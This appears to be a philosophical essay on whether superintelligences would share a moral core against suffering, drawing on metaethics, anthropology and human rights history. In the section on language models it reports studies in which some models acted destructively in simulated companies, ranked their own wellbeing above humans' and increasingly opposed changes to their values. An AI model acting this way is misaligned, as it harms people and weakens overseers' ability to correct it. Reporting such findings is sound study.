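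Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. A core against suffering wouldn't protect workers who did enjoy their work, even if the arrangement was wrong in other ways. But a designer could also remove the complaints and leave the suffering. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came from oppressed groups who protested, went on strike and built movements, and that chickens can't do this. Workers designed to be unable to complain couldn't either, so any consequences for making them suffer would have to come from other minds.

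An experiment may have no painless substitute, because suffering can be what the agent wants to study. To find out how a new kind of mind breaks down under extreme stress, it may have to cause a breakdown. By Rowe's definition, this suffering isn't gratuitous if the knowledge is a greater good and the agent can't get it in a less harmful way. Francione describes a human parallel in the US Animal Welfare Act, which allows pain that is "scientifically necessary". Researchers judge what is necessary, and the Department of Agriculture has no power to rule on the content of their research. Francione mentions one experiment in which researchers burned an unanaesthetised pig with a blowtorch. A superintelligence would have at least as much discretion as those researchers, unless other superintelligences insisted on inspecting its work.

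Detailed simulations could be worse because an agent might run so many of them, perhaps repeating the same war millions of times with slightly different starting conditions. If a model of a person is detailed enough to be conscious, simulating a war means putting real people through one. The agent could use a cruder model or stop each run before the worst part, but its predictions would then be less accurate. If it is competing with rivals for a galaxy, a small improvement in accuracy could gain it a great deal of G.

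Some people who doubt that reflective agents would agree on much else still expect them to agree that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when doing so would set back their other goals only slightly. They have good reason to expect this. Factory farming survives partly because ending it would be costly, and people who care only a little about animals might switch to substitutes that tasted the same and cost no more. A superintelligence should be very good at finding such substitutes.

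It would also have to find many of them only once. Suppose the research needed to design a painless worker costs R units of G, and that each of N workers would otherwise suffer s units. If the painless workers are just as productive, the research is worthwhile whenever λNs is greater than R. With R at 1,000, s at 1 and N at a million billion, any λ above one trillionth is enough. So an agent that cared only very slightly about suffering would still pay for the research if it planned to build enough workers. (An agent using the tie-breaker wouldn't, because the research costs some G.)

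The arithmetic is much less favourable when each painless worker is slightly less productive than a suffering one. If a painless worker produces c fewer units of G, the agent switches to painless workers only if λs is greater than c, however many workers it builds. Experiments and simulations may often be like this, since the agent would lose some information each time it avoided causing pain. Nobody knows how much useful suffering would remain after a superintelligence had looked for painless alternatives, and the forecast sets no limit on it. An agent with a λ of 0.000001 does prevent suffering when it loses little enough G by doing so, but it still picks plan A.

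## Thin and thick moral concepts: agreeing on words without agreeing on content

Agents could differ over other words in the core besides "gratuitous". Two superintelligences might both sincerely say that pointless suffering is wrong but mean different things by "wrong", or they might agree on what counts as cruelty without both thinking it is bad.

Philosophers divide moral concepts into thin and thick ones. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Thick concepts, such as cruel, loyal, generous and selfish, do both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, an act can't be selfish unless the agent somehow puts herself ahead of others, whereas almost any kind of act could be bad. (A thin core is thin in another sense, because it contains few principles. Those principles can use either kind of concept,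 and "cruelty is wrong" uses both.)

### What would explain the agreement

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He said that such concepts guide action and that the world guides how people apply them. Calling a man unfaithful gives people a reason to treat him differently, but as *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* points out, the accuser must withdraw the charge if it turns out that the man never broke an agreement.

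People who share a thick concept can therefore be right or wrong about when it applies, and Williams thought they could have moral knowledge. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same thick concepts and never question them. They can know that an act was cowardly in much the way they know other facts about their neighbours. A visitor may understand the word and accept that what they say is true, yet be unwilling to use it herself because she doesn't share their way of life. Williams compared her to someone who knows the slang of a school she doesn't attend. If the pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", she can agree that a pupil's statement "Robertson is at Weeds" is true, although only pupils may properly use the name.

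Once the members ask whether their way of life is good, they need thin concepts, and Williams thought the world doesn't guide the use of those. Asking may also lead them to give up their old concepts, along with whatever they knew by using them, so he concluded that "reflection can destroy knowledge". This is contentious, since people might keep a concept and only stop endorsing its evaluation. But if he is right, superintelligences that reflect for a very long time will do most of their moral thinking in thin terms, where he thought knowledge was least likely.

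Williams contrasted this with science. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer represents how things are. Investigators quite unlike us could arrive at the same physics, even if they had no use for concepts like "green" or "grass". He saw no hope of explaining agreement on general moral conclusions that way. He allowed that human beings might well converge in ethics, but thought something other than moral truth would explain it.

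The explanation matters for a forecast about superintelligences, because agreement that comes from a common nature or history should extend roughly as far as that nature or history does. Williams thought the only intelligible way to make ethics objective was to work out the best human life from facts about human nature, and he doubted this would succeed. Even if it did, only rules of restraint, like those in a nonaggression treaty, would govern our relations with extraterrestrials, and other animals would at most benefit from an ethics that wasn't primarily about them. Superintelligences that based an ethics on their own nature might put humans in the position of the extraterrestrials or the animals.

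Moral realists who compare ethics with mathematics would expect more agreement than this. Williams replied that every consistent piece of mathematics, however trivial, is part of mathematics, while consistent moral outlooks can conflict. Mathematics includes both Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, but nobody can both kill one person to save five and refuse to. A realist could answer that only one consistent moral outlook is true and that superintelligences would find it. She would then have to explain how its truth leads anyone to believe it, and Williams didn't think a convincing explanation existed.

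He did expect some vague, universal beliefs to survive reflection, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill someone. This belief is a natural candidate for the thin core, but an agent that counts producing crystals as a special reason can accept it too.

### Walzer's reversal

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer argued that morality starts out detailed and particular to each culture, and that the small universal core is drawn from these detailed moralities. He recalled a television clip from 1989 in which people marched through Prague carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and felt he could have marched with them. They wanted their leaders to stop lying, and they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to privileges for the party elite. They weren't defending a theory of truth or of justice. When the same people later designed a health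 service, they would argue from their own history and ideals, and Walzer didn't think outsiders had to agree with them.

In his view, people start with a thick morality, full of local detail, and the thin one shows up on particular occasions when several thick moralities overlap. Thin morality is an abstraction from the thick ones and can't be their foundation.

Walzer could understand the signs because he had a thick morality of his own, with its own stories of liars and unjust judges. The crystal-maker may have nothing comparable. It accepts that pointless suffering is wrong, but without familiar cases it has less to guide it in judging a new one, such as a mind that can be paused halfway through a moment of agony. This point is weaker if the agent reached the principle by argument and can use the argument to decide new cases, or if it is an AI that has read most of what humans have written,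 which includes many thick moralities. There is a long-running dispute over whether reading about a morality is enough to apply its concepts.

### Could an indifferent outsider apply "cruel"?

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a thick concept has two separable parts, a description and an evaluation. On this view, calling an act "cruel" means roughly that it has certain features and that one ought not to do acts with those features. If Hare is right, a superintelligence that does not care about victims can still learn the description, and a group of agents can include it in their shared core.

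John McDowell argued that no such description is available. If one were, an outsider could learn to sort new cases exactly as competent speakers do while having no idea why they mind cruelty, which McDowell thought impossible. A beating, a practical joke and a long silence can all be cruel, and it is hard to see what they have in common without understanding what is bad about them. Philosophers call this claim "shapelessness", because cruel acts form no pattern that can be picked out in purely non-evaluative terms. Shklar's change to her definition of cruelty gives the claim some support, since an outsider who had learned only the first version could not have known that it left out emotional pain.

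People who think the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Stephan Burton analysed thick concepts as meaning that something is good or bad because of some particular instance of a description. "Selfish" would mean something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Putting oneself first isn't always selfish, so the description alone doesn't settle which acts count, but it remains distinct from the evaluation. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors unconnected with evaluation can explain why such concepts seem to have no shape. Many ordinary words are hard to pin to a fixed definition. For example, no single height makes a person, a giraffe and a building tall. A non-evaluative description may also match "cruel"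 exactly without being part of its meaning, as "H2O" matches "water". Someone would then have to discover that description, and a superintelligence would be well placed to do so.

Even if McDowell is right, an agent that applies "cruel" correctly need not object to cruelty. Williams, who was sympathetic to McDowell's argument, held that an insightful observer has to grasp the point of a concept in imagination but doesn't have to share it. So the argument gives a reason to think that agents who use "cruel" well understand something about why humans hate cruelty, but they may not hate it themselves. A core of agreement in thick terms would still be more valuable than one in thin terms, because "never be cruel" leaves less to interpretation than "never do wrong". But agents with nothing like human concerns would have less reason to adopt the thick core.

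### What language models have learned

Language models are the closest thing we have to a test of this. They use words like "cruel" and "loyal" fluently, but they learned them from text, without growing up in a community. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during pretraining, when models learn to predict text, they pick up the distinctions people draw between kinds of moral concern.

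*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studied open-weight models using six linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each probe was for one category from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probes found six directions in this activity that overlapped somewhat but stayed distinct, so the models had more than a single detector for moral content. The relationships among the categories seemed to reflect the statistics of the training text.

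This evidence fits Williams's insightful observer, because the models can follow a moral practice without reliably being guided by it. It is less clearly evidence against McDowell. The models are outsiders that have apparently learned to apply the words, but they learned from billions of sentences by people who do mind cruelty. Those sentences express the writers' evaluations, so a model may have found the pattern in human reactions and not in any neutral features of the acts.

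*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this by asking a model whether an action is wrong when someone else takes it, then putting the model in a matching situation and recording what it does. A model can condemn an action in others and still take it itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. Some models that did well on tests of moral judgement acted destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflicted. More reasoning may not close the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the gap persisted even when they reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting their finished replies helped more reliably than correcting their reasoning along the way.

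Humans also profess values they don't act on, so we shouldn't conclude too much when AI systems do the same. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that 47 people and ten models professed with the values their decisions expressed, and found only a weak match in both groups. Someone who condemns cruelty and is then cruel under pressure wasn't necessarily pretending. Still, the results make fluent moral talk poor evidence of how a system will act.

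A more surprising result from the same study is that the ten models made almost identical decisions across 3,000 real-world dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. This looks like moral convergence, so we can ask Williams's question about what best explains it. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, which could produce this agreement whether or not there are any moral truths. The agreement is some reason to think that superintelligences descended from such models would start out closer together than the theorem-prover and the crystal-maker, but we can infer very little from it about minds with different starting points.

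### The same word for different properties

Agents can also agree on a sentence because they are talking about different things. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a planet called Moral Twin Earth to challenge certain kinds of moral realism. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide what to do and to criticise each other, but a different property shapes their use of the words. Suppose that on Earth the property is an act's effect on everyone's welfare, and on Moral Twin Earth it is whether the act violates certain duties.

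Some realists hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, just as "water" refers to H2O because that is what fills our lakes and rivers. Suppose one property regulates the use of "wrong" on Earth and another regulates it on Twin Earth. On this view, the word refers to different properties on the two planets, so an Earthling who says that it isn't wrong to kill one person to save five and a Twin Earthling who says that it is could both be speaking the truth. Horgan and Timmons found this incredible, because the two plainly disagree about what to do, and concluded that this theory of moral language is wrong.

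Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, develops a problem that arises if another community could have a concept, *ought\**, that guides its members' actions exactly as *ought* guides ours but picks out a different property. I may know that I ought to do one thing and that I ought\* to do another. I can tell myself that I ought to do what I ought to do, but they can say just as truly that they ought\* to do what they ought\* to do. If I appeal to reasons, they can appeal to reasons\*. Each community tracks its own truths equally well, and every attempt to show that one set of concepts is better seems to use a concept from one of the sets. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase borrowed from Tristram McPherson.

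Suppose two superintelligences each have one of these two concepts. Both accept that causing pointless suffering is wrong, one because it lowers total welfare and the other because it violates a duty not to harm. The first proposes to kill a man painlessly and replace him with someone happier. It says this isn't wrong, the second says it is, and each is correct in its own sense of the word. They would presumably notice the ambiguity within moments and could translate for each other perfectly. But this wouldn't bring them closer to agreement, because neither has made a mistake that further reflection could correct.

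Eklund thinks this is a problem mainly for what he calls ardent realism. *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"* (Drake 2020) traces that view to the thought that reality itself values certain ways of acting. A less ambitious realist can accept that there are facts about what one ought to do and facts about what one ought\* to do, and claim nothing further. That may be Eklund's own position, but it removes the main reason to expect realism to make superintelligences converge.

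Ardent realists can respond by appealing to reference magnetism. On this theory, some properties are "elite", meaning roughly that they mark the deepest divisions in reality, and words tend to refer to an elite property even when another property fits the speakers' usage slightly better. For example, people who mistook pyrite for gold were still talking about gold, and were wrong about the pyrite. If moral wrongness is elite, both superintelligences are talking about it, and at least one of them has false beliefs about it that reflection could correct.

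*Magnetism and Practical Terms* points out a limit of the theory: if several morally relevant properties are elite, some speakers may refer to a different one than others do. J. R. G. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" without magnetism, using a theory of how to interpret a speaker that relies on assumptions about what is right or reasonable. Someone who takes Eklund's problem seriously will ask why the interpreter should use *reasonable* and not an alternative concept, *reasonable\**. Eklund also argues that the difficulty could return even if any word that plays the role of "ought" must refer to the same property, because a community might have a whole system of action-guiding concepts with no straightforward counterparts to ours.

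A more practical worry is that if an agent finds out that its word "wrong" refers to a property it doesn't care about, it can coin a new word for the property it does care about and go on acting as before.

### Two utilitarians with different universes

Even if two agents avoid these problems and accept the same complete moral theory in the same sense, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this could still be far too little agreement. Their example, in an essay for Forethought, is two people who both become classical utilitarians, so each wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Few moral theories are simpler or leave less room for argument about what matters. Yet the two still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had.

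Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open questions free parameters. One of the utilitarians might fill a galaxy with tiny minds that each feel the same intense bliss, and the other with large minds absorbed in enormously complex music. Each could regard the other's galaxy as mostly wasted. If they disagree about which structures are conscious, one may think the other's galaxy contains no conscious beings.

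Superintelligences would probably settle some of this through better science. If two agents agree on what consciousness is, whether a given machine has it is largely a factual question. Which experiences are best is harder to settle. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume in their argument that moral anti-realism is true, so nothing in the experiences themselves objectively shows how valuable they are. The two agents would then have to rely on their own preferences, and human preferences, which evolved among a tiny range of experiences, give very little guidance about the rest. A realist can hold that there is a fact about which experience is best and that both agents might discover it.

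More complicated moral theories leave more details to agree on. Agents who value things besides pleasure need to agree on what those things are, how to trade them off, and whether doubling the amount of something doubles its value. If two agents had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of twenty such questions, independently, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all twenty. This is only an illustration, since real moral questions aren't independent and some disagreements would matter little, but it shows how agents could agree about almost everything and still want different universes.

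More reflection won't necessarily help, because agents can also differ in how they reflect. Each has to decide how much to trust its first intuitions, how highly to value simplicity, and how far to move from its starting views. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone ten metres. They are close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart.

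A moral core against suffering raises many of the same questions. Two agents with identical principles and the same λ could disagree about whether a factory contains a billion victims or none.

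## What moral universals among humans show

Humanity is the only known case of reflective beings who share some moral rules and disagree about the rest. If a thin core of shared rules were enough for a good future, the rules that humans share should already have done a great deal of good. The comparison somewhat understates how much good a core could do, because people, unlike the agents in the scenario, often break rules they believe in. But human history still shows what can happen when a shared rule leaves open whom it protects and what counts as breaking it.

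### Seven rules in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory picks out seven kinds of behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours, and predicts that every society will consider them good. The study used 3,460 paragraphs about the morals of 60 societies around the world, written by anthropologists and other observers. These contained 962 judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance.

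*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a program to count morally loaded words, such as "clan" or "ownership", in 9,653 paragraphs.

| Behaviour | Share of 60 societies, read by people (Curry and colleagues) | Share of 256 societies, read by machine (Alfano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 78% |
| Helping relatives | 78% | 80% |
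| Helping one's group | 73% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Bravery (the machine also counted generosity) | 53% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 47% |

The machine's figures are too high. In the original 60 societies, it detected fairness in 58 per cent, while human readers had found it in 15 per cent. The human readers' figures are probably too low, since anthropologists may not have written about every rule a society had. Neither problem much weakens the main finding that no society in the hand-coded sample considered any of the seven behaviours bad overall.

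None of the seven rules forbids causing pain, which gives little support to the hope for a shared moral core against suffering. The researchers looked only for their seven behaviours, so they could not have found a rule against causing pain even if every society had one. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom guessed that punching a stranger in the face would get you into trouble in any community, and suggested that this kind of wrong may be more central to morality than bravery or property. He is probably right, but he offered this as an intuition. The universals with the best evidence are rules for getting along in a group, and they include obeying superiors and taking revenge, which could easily make a future worse.

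The study also couldn't measure how strongly people held each rule. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently. Some put family before the wider group, while others did the reverse. One society treated revenge as an overwhelming duty, while another put keeping the peace first.

### The same ranking with different verdicts

Experiments on moral judgement have found similar results. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website about three versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. In Switch, you divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. Loop is the same, except that the worker's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, you push a large man into the trolley's path. On average across countries,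 81 per cent of participants would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. The participants chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so they don't represent their countries well.

People in each country found the same sacrifice easiest to accept, but the share who accepted each sacrifice varied a lot between countries. Two agents could likewise agree that pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley, even if one would push him and the other would refuse.

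People also disagree about how much intentions matter. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told 322 people in ten societies stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or the person had a motive, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it. Overall, intent multiplied by five the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. Among the Yasawa of Fiji and the Himba of Namibia, intent made no significant difference overall. The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes a later experiment in which indigenous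 Yasawa islanders judged accidental harm more harshly than North Americans did.

The agents would have to settle this before they could agree on whether the unintended suffering in the crystal-maker's factories is wrong.

### Whom the rules protect

Awad and colleagues note that every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide, but that cultures disagree about which. Much of this disagreement is about whom a rule protects and in what circumstances. Curry and colleagues counted not stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property. They also found that societies varied in what people could own, which in some places included other people. One text that Alfano and colleagues examined reports that the Bedouin regarded taking an enemy's cattle as something to be proud of, not as robbery.

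Slave-owners and conquerors killed people without giving up the rule against murder. In 1669 the assembly of colonial Virginia decided that a master who killed a slave while punishing him for resistance had committed no felony. The assembly reasoned that murder required malice, and that nobody could be presumed to destroy his own property out of malice. From 1513 Spanish conquerors in the Americas read out a document called the *Requerimiento*, often to people who knew no Spanish. It ordered them to submit to the Church and the Crown, and declared that if they refused, any deaths that followed would be their own fault.

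People restrict the scope of their rules in milder ways too. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read 237 adults seven short stories about serious wrongs, including a rape, a theft and a man beating his wife. About 95 per cent of the judgements were "bad" or "extremely bad". The researchers then asked each person how bad the act would be if a local authority said it was not bad, if it had happened long ago, or if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Approval from an authority also made the judgements less severe, though the effect was significant in only four of the societies. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports the same pattern in Seoul and Los Angeles.

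Asking people the same question again with one detail changed may encourage them to change their answer, so the real effect could be smaller. Judging an act less bad also doesn't mean judging it acceptable. But the effect still matters, because nearly everyone in the study endorsed these rules and future victims may be in distant galaxies.

### Agreement "on condition that no one asks us why"

In December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Declaration, which bans slavery and torture, is probably the best-known attempt to write down a moral core for everyone. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who had taken part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights, said that when somebody expressed amazement that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, one of those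 involved replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

Leaving the reasons out of the Declaration made agreement possible, much as Walzer's outsider could march for "Truth" and "Justice" without sharing the marchers' plans. But people need the reasons when a new case comes up. Two people can support every article of the Declaration and still disagree about whether a digital mind has rights. Someone who thinks that rights come from being made in God's image will probably not extend them to a digital mind, while someone who bases them on the capacity to suffer may have to.

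The Declaration was not legally binding. France voted for it, but the French army tortured prisoners during the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962. The UN later adopted a binding treaty, the Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987 and allows no exceptions for war or any other emergency. Applying the treaty still depends on how torture is defined. The United States ratified it in 1994, and in a 2002 memo on US law against torture, the Justice Department argued that physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure, to count as torture. The department withdrew the memo two years later.

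Researchers disagree about whether ratification reduces torture. Oona Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries and found that those that had ratified human rights treaties often behaved worse than she would otherwise have expected. One possible reason is that governments earn praise for ratifying whether or not they change anything. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that the torture treaty helped in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so, where citizens had a reason to invoke it and some chance of succeeding. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that the earlier data were misleading because monitors such as Amnesty International had, over time, looked harder for abuses and counted more acts as abuse. After he corrected for this, countries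 that had ratified the treaty tended to have better records.

Fariss's correction seems reasonable. But governments that intend to stop torturing people are probably more willing to sign, so his result doesn't prove that the treaty caused the improvement. If Simmons is right, the treaty works mainly where people other than the torturers have some power, but chickens and digital workers designed never to complain would have no power.

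### Abolition and the decline of violence

The abolition of slavery is the best historical evidence in favour of a thin core. Opponents of abolition already believed that kidnapping and killing innocent people was wrong, so abolitionists had to persuade them only that the rule covered Africans too. In 1787 they made this argument on a medallion showing a man in chains asking, "Am I not a man and a brother?" A shared rule that people apply only to some groups at least gives others something to appeal to when they argue for extending it.

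Some people also paid a lot to extend moral concern to more people. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country nearly 2 per cent of its national income every year for sixty years. This is good evidence that people can give a moral concern great weight as well as apply it widely.

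Forethought points out that many other countries abolished slavery under British pressure, and that outward conformity often turns into real belief later. It also cites the Mormon Church, whose president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Convergence of this kind reflects who had the power, and the result could have been much worse if a different country had had it.

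Violence has declined in some respects as well. Historians estimate that homicide in western Europe fell from a few dozen killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one today. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argued that violence of most kinds has fallen over the long run. The decline is less certain for war. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that the largest wars are so rare that several decades without one don't establish a trend.

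Even where the decline is clear, a shared rule can't fully explain it, because medieval Europeans already believed that murder was wrong. The conditions around the rule changed, including courts, police, trade and ideas about honour. In a world of superintelligences, the rule might survive while the institutions that made people follow it disappear.

The wider trend towards liberal values raises the same doubt. Forethought suggests that the trend may owe a lot to luck in who industrialised first and who won the major wars. Liberal values may also have spread because liberal societies did better economically, or because global trade rewarded conformity. None of these causes would necessarily continue once human labour had no economic value.

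### From humans to superintelligences

Humans agree on some moral values partly because they are so alike. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces values back to the needs of living things, which must find food and avoid danger to survive. All humans inherited bodies that hurt when damaged, and their children need years of care. Neither might be true of superintelligences, and two that were built differently might have very little in common.

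Humans also need one another. The theory that Curry and colleagues tested predicts that societies will care most about the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most. That could explain why the texts mention duties to relatives and elders far more often than fairness. By the same logic, superintelligences would have little reason to include humans in their rules, as Hart's truisms also suggested. The trolley experiments fit this view too. Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice one person for five in countries where it is hard to make new friends, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is riskier where lost friends are hard to replace. An agent that needed no friends would not have this reason to reject the sacrifice.

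Humans also agree on some things that aren't in the anthropologists' list, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. Much of this is agreement on means, as in the example of the two theories of wellbeing. Forethought imagines two people with different ultimate values, each listing improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might start with curing easily treatable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, and they could match for a long way down. But superintelligences could quickly make all the improvements the lists share, and after that the next step towards one person's ideal may rule out the other's.

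Humans have done little moral reflection so far, and they have done it with similar brains. Forethought expects their moral views to diverge further when people can redesign their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

However, some human moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and superintelligences would make fewer mistakes of that kind. They would also be better at noticing when a bad argument is used to limit a rule's scope, as the Virginia assembly's was. So they might agree on more than humans do if they started from similar values, but the human evidence can't show whether they would.

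### Do the values of language models converge?

Language models are the one kind of non-human mind whose moral agreement researchers can already measure. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. For each model they then worked out how much it valued each outcome. They treated the value of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

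P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when the means are equal and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

This gave a list of values for each model, and the researchers compared the lists. The more capable two models were, the more similar their lists tended to be, even when the models came from different families. Part of this trend may reflect less noise in the larger models' answers. Small models' preferences often contradict each other, which makes any two small models look less alike, whereas the largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) less than 1 per cent of the time. Many of the outcomes also had little to do with morality, so models could agree on many of them without sharing any moral principle.

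Other studies have found mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to human judgements about whom a self-driving car should save, and vary less in how close they come. But the improvement follows a power law with an exponent of only 0.10. If the remaining gap shrinks at that rate, halving it takes a model about a thousand times larger. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire from moral psychology and found instead that models differed more from one another and from a representative sample of people as they became more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Sachdeva in which models judged everyday disputes from an online forum. Each model's judgements were fairly consistent, but the models agreed little with one another.

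These results are hard to reconcile with the near-identical decisions of ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing*. How much models agree probably depends on the questions and on which models researchers compare. Training can also make models more decisive without making them agree. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger and newer models give much more decisive answers to moral dilemmas, probably because developers train them on human preferences in a way that penalises non-committal replies.

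Even a clear trend towards agreement would be weak evidence that minds in general converge. Mazeika and colleagues think the most likely cause is that developers train large models on overlapping data. Suppose that models trained on the same human writing would agree with a probability of 0.95 if reflective minds tend to discover moral truths, and 0.90 if they don't. Seeing them agree should then raise the odds that reflective minds tend to discover moral truths by only about 6% (0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06). Systems that had learned without human text and still came to condemn pointless suffering would be much better evidence.

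Superintelligences that descend from language models may inherit human moral rules, along with the human habit of applying them unequally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes that training mostly on English text can tilt models towards Western values. Mazeika and colleagues found stranger inequalities in GPT-4o, whose choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, such a model may well deny preferring one country's people to another's. The larger models in the study were also more opposed to future changes in their values, though the researchers saw no sign that they actively resisted such changes.

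## Human values that rational argument might never reach

Human societies generally approve of helping relatives, but a superintelligence could reflect for a very long time without coming to care about anyone's relatives. Some human values are agent-relative, meaning they give a particular agent a reason because of her relation to something, as with a mother and her own child. Some depend on what sort of animal humans happen to be. Parental love has both features, since parents love particular children and a species that abandoned its eggs might never feel that love.

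### A principle about one's own children

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone, from agent-relative ones. He thought that a bad headache gives everyone some reason to want it to stop, while a person's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro gives a reason mainly to that person. These examples fit the idea of a thin core well, because suffering looks bad from every point of view, while personal projects and attachments may matter only to the people who have them.

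Parents' reasons have this form: for every agent x, x has reason to favour x's child. This principle gives a woman called Maria a reason to favour her child, but it gives a superintelligence without children no reason to favour anyone. The superintelligence can believe the principle and be fully moved by it without gaining any reason to help Maria's child. If it thinks of its copies as its children, the principle even gives it a reason to put them ahead of humans.

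Even full motivational convergence wouldn't be enough here, because two parents who agree completely that parents should favour their own children can still fight over whose child gets the last place in a lifeboat.

An impartial agent could support other people's attachments for impartial reasons. Children usually do better when someone loves them in particular, and most people would be miserable without their friends and families. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, adds that breaking an attachment hurts, which gives others a reason to favour the things people are attached to. That reason would hold even if the core were only about suffering.

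This is a good argument for leaving human families alone, but it protects them only if nothing else would serve the core better. An agent that cared only about suffering could prevent grief by altering people so they no longer missed one another, or by painlessly killing everyone at once. An agent that promoted wellbeing would support parental love until it found an arrangement that produced more wellbeing.

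*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) describes a case in which you lose something you value, but the loss makes way for something you will value even more, leaving you very slightly better off. Nebel thinks that other people should still prevent the loss if they easily can, and that concern for your overall welfare can't explain why. An agent that cared only about welfare would replace your friends with slightly better ones. Most people would object to this. A core that required agents to respect preferences might prevent the replacement, but impartial concern for wellbeing would not.

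### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen also worried about replacement. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. On his view, we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and both differ from valuing the amount of value it contains.

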